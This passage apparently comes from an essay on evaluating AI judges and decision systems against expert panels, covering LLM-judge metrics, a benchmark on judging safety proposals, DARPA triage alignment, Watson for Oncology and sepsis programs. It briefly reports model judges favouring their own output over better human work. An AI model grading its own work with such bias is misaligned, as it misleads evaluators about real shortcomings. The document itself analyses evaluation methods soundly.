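The order of the stages is sensible, and so is the rule that developers may adjust the judge to fit the standards but not the reverse. The thresholds are less convincing. The experts' agreement on political lean was below 0.67, but Goldfarb and colleagues still tested the judge on it while they continued to work on the standard. For state control and neutrality, the confidence intervals for alpha extend down to 0.52 and 0.60, so agreement on those may be below the threshold too.

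An F1 of 0.70 can also be easy to reach when one label is much more common than the others, because the scores in the table are averages over the labels, weighted by how common each label is. If 90% of sources were free of state control, a judge that never flagged state control would score about 0.85. The threshold used by Goldfarb and colleagues would not rule out such a judge on its own, but they also report an unweighted average of 0.95 for this task, which does.

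A more basic problem is that the two columns are on different scales, so an alpha of 0.72 between experts and the judge's F1 of 0.86 against their settled answers do not show whether the judge does as well as another expert. Goldfarb and colleagues also describe measuring the judge's alpha, which would allow a comparison, but they report only precision, recall and F1 for the judge. Leaving out one expert at a time would be another option, but it requires at least three experts per case, and they had two.

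Their judge identified poor sources much better than judges built without expert help. Its kappa was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the judges that two AI coding agents built from a short task description. The agents never saw the experts' labels or standards and had to devise their own scales, so the result shows that they could not guess what the experts wanted. The expert-guided judge agreed well with the experts on individual labels, but its scores for the overall sourcing quality of whole answers correlated with theirs at only 0.37.

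### Judging proposals for AI safety research

Research proposals are harder to judge than news sources because there are few rules to write down. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

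Baig and colleagues built the test from 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

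The filtering greatly affected agreement. Other researchers agreed with the full set of initial preferences only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and with strongly confident preferences after discussion 68% of the time. The 77% therefore applies to clear cases, and researchers would do worse on an ordinary set of proposals.

The human figure follows the leave-one-out principle, since it comes from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the answer. Often a different researcher scored each proposal in a pair, and Baig and colleagues compared the two scores. They think this slightly underestimates human agreement, because people use the scale differently. But they also excluded ties, which could raise the human figure, while the models had to give a preference for every pair. They used the same data to check that their filters raised agreement,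 which may also make 77% a little optimistic.

None of this is likely to explain the whole 17-point gap. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 4 to 30 points. The pairs reuse 50 proposals, so the real uncertainty is larger. Fable 5 would clearly fail a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, as anyone who uses a model to compare two things should. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models did 17 points better on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

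A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, but the other models did not improve consistently. More time might also have changed the researchers' preferences, and so the answers used to score the models.

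None of the other frontier models Baig and colleagues tested did clearly better than guessing, and the weakest chose correctly only about 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score under 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers worse proposals. But an evaluator can't assume that a model will judge well because it is good at other work.

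### Judges that prefer their own work

A model judge needs particular scrutiny when it grades its own output. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of models on real work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In the November round, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch graded the work by hand. If the models had graded it, this preference could have hidden the shortcomings that the tests were meant to find.

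An overall agreement rate can hide a judge's preference for its own work. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 85% of 80 comparisons between other systems, but on only half of 20 comparisons between its own work and a person's. Its overall agreement is 78%, which would look fine if the experts agreed with one another at the same rate. The evaluator should therefore include enough comparisons of the judge's own work with human work, and report the agreement rate on them separately.

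Using a judge from another developer may help but is not a complete solution. DeShong and colleagues cite research that links a judge's preference for a text to how familiar the text is to it, as well as to whether a model from its own family wrote it. To check for family bias, they compare how much a judge favours its own family's outputs with how much an unrelated judge favours them, since those outputs may simply be better. None of their judges met the criterion for bias. Without experts' marks, though, this check would miss a preference that both judges shared, such as one for machine-written over human-written prose.

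## Matching a machine to a chosen expert when no answer is right

When experts agree on the facts but weigh them differently, a majority vote shows only which priorities are most common. Suppose a car hits a thief and a bystander who was trying to stop him. The thief has the worse injuries, and only one medic is there. Asked what they would do, 60 of 100 medics say they would treat the thief first because of his injuries, and 40 say they would treat the bystander first because the thief caused the accident. Scoring a machine against the majority would mark it wrong for treating the bystander first, although the 40 medics who would do the same judged the injuries just as well as the other 60.

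A survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), separates what a model should do about disagreement from whose judgements define success. One approach is to choose a person and test whether the machine decides as she would. DARPA took this approach in its In the Moment programme, which began with triage, the sorting of casualties by priority. The programme's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), concerns decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted people often disagree. In one of its examples, the commander of a combat hospital would want an autonomous system to decide as he does, because he would probably be held responsible for its decisions. In another, soldiers with little medical training use a system modelled on a group of experienced medics.

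The method has a precedent in medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so developers check whether a program's line falls within the spread of the radiologists' lines. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposed applying the same check to the priorities behind people's decisions.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

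The programme describes a person's priorities by scoring attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

- merit focus: how much a medic takes account of patients' moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus: how much the medic favours patients connected to her own unit
- personal safety: how much she puts her own safety first when in danger
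- search or stay: how much she prefers looking for more casualties to treating those she has found

No official list of attributes exists, and earlier studies in the programme used different ones. Researchers measure attributes with probes, which are questions that make a medic choose between courses of action. Observing choices is more reliable than asking medics what they value, because physicians' stated priorities can differ from their clinical decisions, according to research cited in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026).

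A probe must separate the attribute from ordinary medical judgement. If a medic treats a badly wounded comrade before a stranger with a sprained ankle, her choice reveals nothing about affiliation focus. A related British trial, described in Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, therefore gave the patients comparable injuries when it tested this attribute. (Dstl is the UK's defence research laboratory.)

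One choice reveals little about a person, so measuring each attribute takes many probes. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues estimated in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025) that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. They used far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next, and smoothed the answers into a probability distribution. Smoothing can't replace the information lost by using fewer probes, but a distribution can distinguish a medic who always gives moderate weight to saving the most lives from one who gives it great weight in some cases and almost none in others, even if their averages are the same.

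### Steering a language model to a profile

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a way to make a language model follow a profile. The model receives a definition of each attribute and five similar examples with known scores. It then scores every available option from 0 to 1 on each attribute. The software, not the model, makes the final choice by picking the option closest to the target profile:

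distance = √Σ(option's score − target)², summed over the attributes

In the example of the thief and the bystander, suppose also that the thief belongs to the medic's unit and the bystander does not. Medic A has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.3. Medic B's scores are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
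| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Treat the bystander first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The system treats the bystander first when it follows A's profile and the thief first when it follows B's. The model has to score the options only once, because the software can compare the same scores with any number of profiles. However, the severity of the men's injuries affects the choice only if it affects the model's scores or has its own attribute. Otherwise, with A's profile, the system could treat the bystander's broken wrist while the thief bled to death.

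A simpler method is to describe the desired attribute in the model's instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a similar case of a thief and a person who had tried to stop him. Without a target attribute, the model chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were worse. When told to give great weight to moral desert, an attribute much like merit focus, it chose to treat the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

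An unsteered model is not neutral. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) attributes much of a deployed triage tool's unsafe behaviour to how it turned its assessments into decisions, partly because nobody had specified how to weigh different errors. The paper recommends stating those priorities in ordinary language.

Ravichandran and colleagues used instructions to steer four models towards a target in a set of triage scenarios, and the models chose the option that fitted the target 66% to 75% of the time. Without a target they scored about 50%, as any model that ignored the target would, because high and low targets call for opposite choices. The scenarios came from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* by Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), who deliberately made it obvious which option expressed which value. The test therefore shows that the models could usually follow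 a clear instruction, which is easier than reproducing a real medic's mixture of priorities.

### Computing the alignment score

An alignment score measures how closely the machine's pattern of choices matches the person's. In the programme's first phase, Cohn and colleagues based it on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of the medic's choices, Q is the machine's, and M is the average of the two, then

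divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score where 1 means perfect alignment.

Suppose a medic's choices give low weight to saving the most lives in 10% of cases, medium weight in 20% and high weight in 70%. A machine whose shares are 10%, 30% and 60% scores 0.99. A machine with the medic's shares reversed (70%, 20% and 10%) still scores 0.63. This second machine has nearly the opposite priorities, yet its score could be mistaken for a fair match, so the score should not be read as a rate of agreement.

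Comparing distributions also ignores which choice belongs to which case. If the medic favours saving the most lives in half the cases and treating the worst injured in the other half, a machine that does the reverse would score a perfect 1 but disagree with her every time. An evaluator should therefore also report agreement on individual cases. Even that may not show whether the machine shares the medic's priorities. In one domain studied in *Whose Alignment?* (2026), models that weighed the considerations very differently had similar accuracy.

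### Whether medics trust a machine that shares their priorities

Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the machine. Early evidence that alignment increases trust was mixed. In Cohn and colleagues' trial with 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust. When the researchers tried again with clearer scenarios, alignment predicted trust for one attribute, the priority given to saving the most lives, but not for the other, the priority given to patients' later quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after they rescored the same data with a new method. The new method may well be better, but researchers who try another analysis after a disappointing result are more likely to find an effect by chance.

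McVay and colleagues' later study, which used the four attributes listed above, is a better test. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant first answered probes that measured their attributes. The researchers then picked the profiles most and least similar to the participant's from a set of target profiles. The participant saw decisions by three AIs and rated how much they trusted each: one steered to the similar profile (aligned), one steered to the dissimilar profile (misaligned), and one with no target (baseline).

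Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 when the AI was matched on one attribute and 0.23 when it was matched on several. Both results were statistically significant, but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The study deliberately included the most and least similar profiles, which probably made the correlation larger than it would be among ordinary decision-makers. The observed relationship still looks much weaker than DARPA's preliminary target for the second phase, an intraclass correlation of 0.5, although the two statistics are different.

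When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which matches DARPA's target for the second phase. This is compatible with the weak correlation. Some people give high ratings to everyone and others to no one, which obscures the effect of alignment on ratings but matters much less when one person compares two deciders. A forced choice also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 92% even if each participant's choices counted as only one observation.

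However, the medics had to choose one of the systems and could not answer "neither", so their choices do not show that they would delegate to either. DARPA's 2022 plan also included a comparison with an experienced human, but McVay and colleagues do not report one. It is therefore unclear whether medics would prefer an aligned machine to a capable colleague with different priorities.

The plan also called for hiding which decisions came from a machine, and in the British trial the medics learned only after the exercise that they had been dealing with AI. This keeps attitudes to AI from affecting the ratings, but it also means the trials do not test whether medics would hand over decisions to something they knew was a machine. Dstl's account of the British trial, published in March 2026, gives no results.

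McVay and colleagues also tested whether the probes predicted what medics did in a more realistic virtual-reality setting, where they could move around the scene of an emergency and treat casualties without a fixed list of options. Their earlier answers to the probes predicted aspects of their behaviour, including the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to threats. This suggests that the probes measure more than how people answer questionnaires. This comparison validates the description of the medic, but does not test how an aligned machine would behave in the same setting.

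These results support the claims that developers can steer a language model towards a person's priorities and that medics are more willing to delegate to the steered model. They do not show that patients do better. People can also trust a machine that shares their mistakes. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Since the participants had no expertise, matching their choices was little evidence that the AI had chosen well.

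### Why competence needs its own test

DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines the attributes as influences on an expert's decisions other than competence and expertise. The programme aims to explain why capable people disagree, and competence cannot explain a disagreement between two equally competent medics. A machine may also match a medic's view of merit exactly but lack the medic's competence, for example by failing to recognise internal bleeding.

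Delegating decisions to a machine therefore requires evidence of both its values and its competence. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person would weigh a machine's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. A highly accurate machine with slightly different priorities could be a better choice than a poorly informed one with the right priorities. Where protocols give a definite answer, developers can test competence directly. Bray (2025) describes a test that compares a system's triage categories with those that three standard protocols assign to more than 10,000 simulated casualties. Passing would show that the system can follow the protocols for simulated casualties, though not necessarily for real patients.

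### The objection to copying a medic's preferences

Some preferences may be wrong to copy even if the machine is competent and the medic trusts it. Affiliation focus is the clearest example. Hu and colleagues, working in the same programme, had earlier classed favouring one's own group as a lack of fairness. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A system that copied a medic who favours her own unit could repeat that preference wherever the army used it, not just with the patients she treats.

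The programme's supporters could reply that measuring a preference does not commit anyone to reproducing it. There are good reasons to measure affiliation focus, although they do not justify steering a machine towards it. Medics may favour their own units without realising it, and the probes could reveal this. A commander who answers for a machine's decisions also has a legitimate interest in how it sets priorities.

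A workable compromise is to decide in advance which attributes may vary. An army could let the machine follow a medic's preference for searching or staying, within limits, and forbid it to consider anyone's unit. Someone other than the medic would have to set those limits, because her trust in the machine doesn't show that her preferences are defensible. If alignment increases trust, a medic who favours her own unit will tend to trust a machine that favours it too. The wounded from other units could be harmed as a result, and nobody in these studies asked them whether they would delegate.

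## Testing whether agreement means good decisions

Two medics can both be right to treat different patients first. Many other decisions have one right answer, even if nobody knows it when the experts vote. If a drug will damage a patient's kidneys, renewing it is a mistake however many physicians approve. For decisions like these, the evaluator needs to know how far a machine's rate of agreement with the panel can differ from its accuracy.

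### Scoring against a panel that is sometimes wrong

Suppose each decision has two options, one of which is right. The machine picks the right one in a share p of cases and the panel in a share q. In a share e of cases both are wrong, and because there is only one wrong option, they then agree. At least one of them is wrong in (1 − p) + (1 − q) − e of cases, so both are right in p + q − 1 + e. Adding the cases in which both are wrong gives

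agreement = p + q − 1 + 2e

If the machine's mistakes are independent of the panel's, e is (1 − p)(1 − q), and the formula becomes pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the panel is right in 85% of cases, four machines would score as follows.

| Machine | Accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| Independent mistakes | 95% | 80.75% | 0.75% | 81.5% |
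| Independent mistakes | 85% | 72.25% | 2.25% | 74.5% |
| Copies the panel | 85% | 85% | 15% | 100% |

If the developers of the copying machine corrected its mistakes one by one, its score would fall from 100% to 85%.

If mistakes are independent, an evaluator who knows q can calculate p = (agreement + q − 1) / (2q − 1), which gives 95% when agreement is 81.5%. But independence is a strong assumption, because difficult cases tend to mislead everyone. A program that learned from physicians' past decisions has also probably learned some of their mistakes, just as physicians on one panel may share mistakes. Without the assumption, p is 0.965 − 2e in this example, and e could be anything from 0 to 0.15. Agreement of 81.5% is therefore compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%.

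With more than two options, the machine and the panel can choose different wrong options, so they may agree less often at the same accuracy. If several options are sound, p and q have no clear meaning and the formula does not apply.

### AlphaGo Zero and the professionals' moves

In the board game Go, one program matched experts' moves less often than another but made better decisions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned only by playing against itself. For comparison, they trained a second neural network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. They then measured each network's agreement rate, which is how often its top-ranked move was the one a professional had played.

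The human-trained network was better at predicting the professionals' moves and who had won their games. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training, so an evaluator who chose between the two by agreement with professionals would have picked the weaker player. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had trained partly on human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

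A smaller experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Silver and colleagues merged two networks, one for choosing moves and one for judging positions. The merged network predicted moves slightly less well, but its playing strength was about 600 Elo points higher, enough on the usual scale to win about 97% of games against the unmerged version.

In Go, it is possible to test whether agreeing with experts means playing well, because the rules determine a winner, usually within hours, and losing harms nobody. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. Two programs can also play each other any number of times under identical conditions. By contrast, a patient's prescription is either renewed or not, and nobody observes what would have happened under the other decision. In the K Health study, adjudicators scored the AI above the physicians more often than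 below them, but those scores were also opinions and didn't measure what happened to patients.

Disagreement with experts does not suggest that a machine is better than they are, either. AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random, and it would have disagreed with professionals then too. Only the results of its games could show whether it was still a beginner or had become strong enough to beat AlphaGo Lee.

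### Watson for Oncology

Cancer treatment has no such score to judge decisions by, and the developers of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended treatments, instead reported how often it agreed with experts. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues compared the program's recommendations with those of the tumour board at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, a group of 12 to 15 specialists who met weekly to discuss complex cases. Several of the researchers were current or former IBM employees.

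The study covered 638 patients with breast cancer. Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hagen reports in *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* that treatments in either of the first two groups could count as agreement, and that the agreement rate was 90%. This rule is generous because the board's choice could count as agreement even if Watson had only listed it "for consideration".

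According to IBM, Watson's recommendations initially matched 73% of the board's original ones, made two years earlier. The board then reviewed the cases again in light of current science. If the 73% and 90% figures cover the same patients and Watson's answers stayed the same, the board must have changed its recommendation for at least 17% of the patients, or more than 100 people.

Comparing Watson and the board using the same medical knowledge is reasonable, because Watson would otherwise score lower for recommending newer treatments. The significance of the increase in agreement depends on which cases the board reconsidered. If it reconsidered only cases where it had disagreed with Watson, agreement could only rise, as in the Doctronic study. Either way, the second review updated the experts' standard but did not test whether the new recommendations were better for the patients.

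To test that, the researchers would have needed to know how long patients lived, whether their cancer returned and what side effects they suffered. Following up these patients would not have been enough, because they had received the treatments their doctors chose, even when Watson recommended something else.

The agreement rate was no evidence that Watson for Oncology's recommendations helped patients. IBM later discontinued the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its Watson Health division's data and analytics business to an investment firm. The discontinuation is no evidence that the recommendations were bad, since a product can fail commercially for many reasons.

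### The AI Clinician and the patients who survived

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) compares a program's recommendations with patient deaths. The program, called the AI Clinician, recommends treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they do not know the best doses. The program learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions, which its developers divided into four-hour blocks. It assigns each block to one of 750 patient states. For each state, it recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, chosen to maximise the estimated chance of surviving for 90 days.

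The developers then examined 79,073 admissions from a separate database. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the program's recommendation, and it rose as doses got further above or below that level.

Severity of illness can produce the same pattern. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, get no vasopressor, and 5% of them die. The other 200 are severely ill, get a large dose, and 40% of them die. A program that never recommends the drug agrees with the doctors about the first group but not the second, so mortality is eight times as high where the doctors disagreed with it. But if 60% of the severely ill would have died without the drug, 40 more patients would have died had the doctors followed the program. Statisticians call this confounding, because severity affects both the treatment and the outcome.

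Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had demonstrated the problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. They trained a similar program on sepsis records and drew mortality curves for it and for two absurd policies, choosing doses at random and never treating anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the difference between the dose a patient received and the recommended dose mostly reflected the dose received. Random doses can also produce such a curve, so it is poor evidence that the AI Clinician's doses are good, although they may be.

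Researchers still use this kind of comparison. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports that patients whose doctors' doses differed more from a new program's had a higher risk of death. The analysis adjusts for other variables, but this helps only if the records include the reasons doctors treated some patients more aggressively.

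### Reweighting past patients

The developers also estimated how patients would have fared under the program's doses by giving more weight to those whose treatment resembled its recommendations. This method is called importance sampling. In its basic form, each patient's weight is

w = Π (probability that the program makes the doctor's choice / probability that doctors make it)

multiplied over all of the patient's treatment decisions. If the program recommends exactly one option in each state, a single different choice by the doctor makes the weight zero. Suppose the two match on 80% of decisions, independently. Only 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, of patients with 13 decisions would count at all.

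In Gottesman and colleagues' test, an average of only 25 of 3,855 patients had any weight. Those patients were not typical, since they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group. One version of the method ranked never treating anyone above all the other policies, because it kept only patients well enough to need neither treatment.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same oddity in the AI Clinician paper, where giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the method barely tests the program on hard cases, because a death doesn't count against the program if it recommended something the doctors did not do. They also built their own version, and gave the example of a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously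 low for hours while their program recommended no treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug score came from keeping only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also objected that their critics had used a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients, and that one patient is weak evidence.

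The objection to the attempted reproduction is fair. The defence of the scoring method is weaker, because recommending more drugs does not ensure that the few patients whose treatment matched the recommendations resemble the rest. Komorowski and colleagues note that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action at least 5% of the time. That rules out wild recommendations in those states, but when doctors chose an action only 5% of the time, there is still little evidence about its effects.

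They called the program a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said that it needed testing on new patients.

### Later tests of sepsis programs

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician against four hazards defined from expert opinion and the medical literature. One was giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Across 984,269 decision points in old records, doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 and the program recommended one at 20,079. The program did better than the doctors on three of the hazards, with no significant difference on the fourth.

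A retrained version recommended only 18,929 hazardous choices. The developers had penalised these same choices during training and counted them in the training data, so the improvement mainly confirms that the training worked. Some of the doctors' choices may also have been sensible. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

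The developers then ran the program on data from current patients, in a study called XP1. It ran in what the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* calls "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. This tests whether the software can handle live data, and how its choices compare with the doctors', without exposing patients to its mistakes. Shadow mode cannot show whether following the program's recommendations would save lives. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next study, with the program running at the bedside in four London intensive care units.

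Other researchers have found reasons for caution about such programs in general. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tried to predict how sepsis patients' condition would change. Adding the doctors' treatments to the data did not significantly improve the predictions. They suggest that doctors treat similar patients so much alike that the records can't show what a different treatment would do.

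A program can also do well on average but fail in certain kinds of cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a sepsis AI on the records of 6,928 patients. By their measure, it improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw the AI's simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. The physicians made better decisions by rejecting some of the advice, and an autonomous version of the AI would lack that check.

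### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A correct decision may be a poor guide to whether a system will decide correctly next time. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) divide a machine's decision into three stages in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. In perception, the machine turns its inputs into a description of the situation. In reasoning, it works out what that description implies. In selection, it chooses an action. Evaluators who score only the action cannot tell which stages worked.

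Suppose the renewal program and a physician both refer a metformin patient whose kidneys are failing. The physician has read her kidney test, but the program has misread her date of birth, taken her for 85, and applied a rule that refers everyone over 80. The comparison correctly records an agreement, but the next week the program approves metformin for a 50-year-old with the same test result.

Sparrow and colleagues use the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 to show that any of several faults can produce the same action. The car hit a pedestrian crossing the road at night, and early reports suggested that its sensors had detected her. Before the investigation had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed possible explanations. The software might have failed in perception, by classifying her as a plastic bag or misjudging where she was. It might have failed in reasoning, by predicting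 that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger and left the response to the safety driver, because braking at every alarm would have caused too many needless stops.

The same uncertainty applies when nothing goes wrong. A car that drives past a plastic bag does what a good driver would do, whether it recognised the bag or failed to detect anything in the road.

Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that could decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube. It recommended the tube much more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. When they let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well, it no longer recommended the tube more often than doctors did. On patients who needed the tube, the first program would have agreed with the doctors for a bad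 reason.

Testing more cases will expose some of these faults, but an autonomous system can meet far more combinations of circumstances than anyone can test. Sparrow and colleagues therefore recommend recording what happens inside the system, such as which objects it detects around it, and comparing that with what was really there. This can be difficult, because the system's processing stages may overlap and its internal description may look nothing like a person's. The description may also be accurate but incomplete, so a car that has no information about temperature could brake badly on ice.

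A simpler check, which needs no access to the program's internal workings, is to change one fact and see whether the decision changes as it should. If the program still refers the metformin patient when her kidney test is normal and nothing else gives cause for concern, her kidneys were not the reason for the referral. If it approves her once her date of birth is legible, it had referred her because it could not read her age.

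### Cases whose answers emerge later

The most direct way to find out whether agreement reflects accuracy is to score both the panel and the machine on cases where a better test later gives the correct answer. Suppose CT scans show that, of 200 chest X-rays, the panel read 170 correctly (85%) and the machine 180 (90%), and that both were wrong about the same 12. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared only about three.

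The machine and the panel agree on 174 X-rays, or 87%. Without the scans, an evaluator who assumed independent mistakes and a panel accuracy of 85% would have calculated a machine accuracy of 103%. That is impossible, so the evaluator would know that the two assumptions could not both be right. With slightly fewer shared mistakes, the result would have been plausible but still too high.

Patients who get a CT scan are usually those whose doctors were worried, so their X-rays may not resemble other patients' X-rays. If a further test is harmless, the evaluator can give it to a random sample of patients instead. For many decisions no such test exists, and a machine that does well on the cases that can be tested may do worse on the others.

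### Planted errors and simulation

The evaluator can also create cases with known answers, for example by adding a dangerous drug interaction to safe renewal requests. Giving the panel and the program the same requests shows which dangers each misses and whether they miss the same ones. This is a good way to look for a mistake that both may have learned, such as an outdated rule about a drug. But the test covers only the dangers that somebody thought to add, and obvious ones can make both the panel and the program seem better than they are.

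Where experts disagree about the right decision, even calling a planted error wrong is a matter of opinion. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, clinicians in a simulated intensive care unit received some deliberately unsafe AI recommendations, which an independent panel of specialists had confirmed were unsafe. The researchers acknowledge the objection that sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer, and that an unusual dose might suit a particular patient.

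When patients are simulated, a program's decisions can affect what happens to them, but the effects are only as realistic as the model. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million courses of illness with the model behind the AI Clinician. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. But these simulated patients received the treatments doctors usually gave, so the match does not show that the model can predict the effect of treatments doctors rarely gave.

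Gottesman and colleagues found that such a prediction can be badly wrong. They gave each survivor 100 points and each death −100, and reduced the points for longer stays. If every patient had survived a stay of average length, the score would have been about 50. Their model predicted about 70 for the program's treatment, which would have required every patient to survive and leave in less than half the usual time.

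### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids confounding because chance, not the severity of the illness, determines which patients get the machine's help. One trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* randomised 15,965 hospital patients. In one group, doctors received an AI's reading of the patient's heart tracing, with a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of this group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other group, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The reduction occurred mainly among patients whose tracings the AI had classed as high-risk, which is where a useful warning should help.

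This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any agreement rate, and it did not require experts to agree with the AI. But this evidence concerns warnings that doctors could act on or ignore. To support a claim about an autonomous system, a trial would have to let the system make the decisions, and there would have to be enough earlier evidence to justify that risk.

A trial at the University of California, San Diego measured both agreement and outcomes. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes its design. Between December 2024 and July 2025, researchers randomised 66 emergency physicians to usual practice or to feedback from a language model. The model read each patient's records and determined whether their care had followed SEP-1, a US checklist for treating sepsis in the first hours. Physicians in the feedback group got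 the model's findings when the patient was discharged.

Clinical Trials Arena reports results for 301 patients. Human experts agreed with the model's determinations in 92% of cases. Compliance with the checklist was 82.9% in the feedback group and 70.1% in the other, a statistically significant difference. Feedback had no significant effect on intensive-care admissions or on deaths within 30 days.

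The 92% figure supports the claim that the model could read a record and apply a checklist about as the experts did. The model did not choose any treatments, so the figure does not show whether it could. Because the physicians were randomised, the results also support the claim that feedback improved compliance. Neither finding establishes that patients benefited, because that also depends on whether better compliance with the checklist saves lives.

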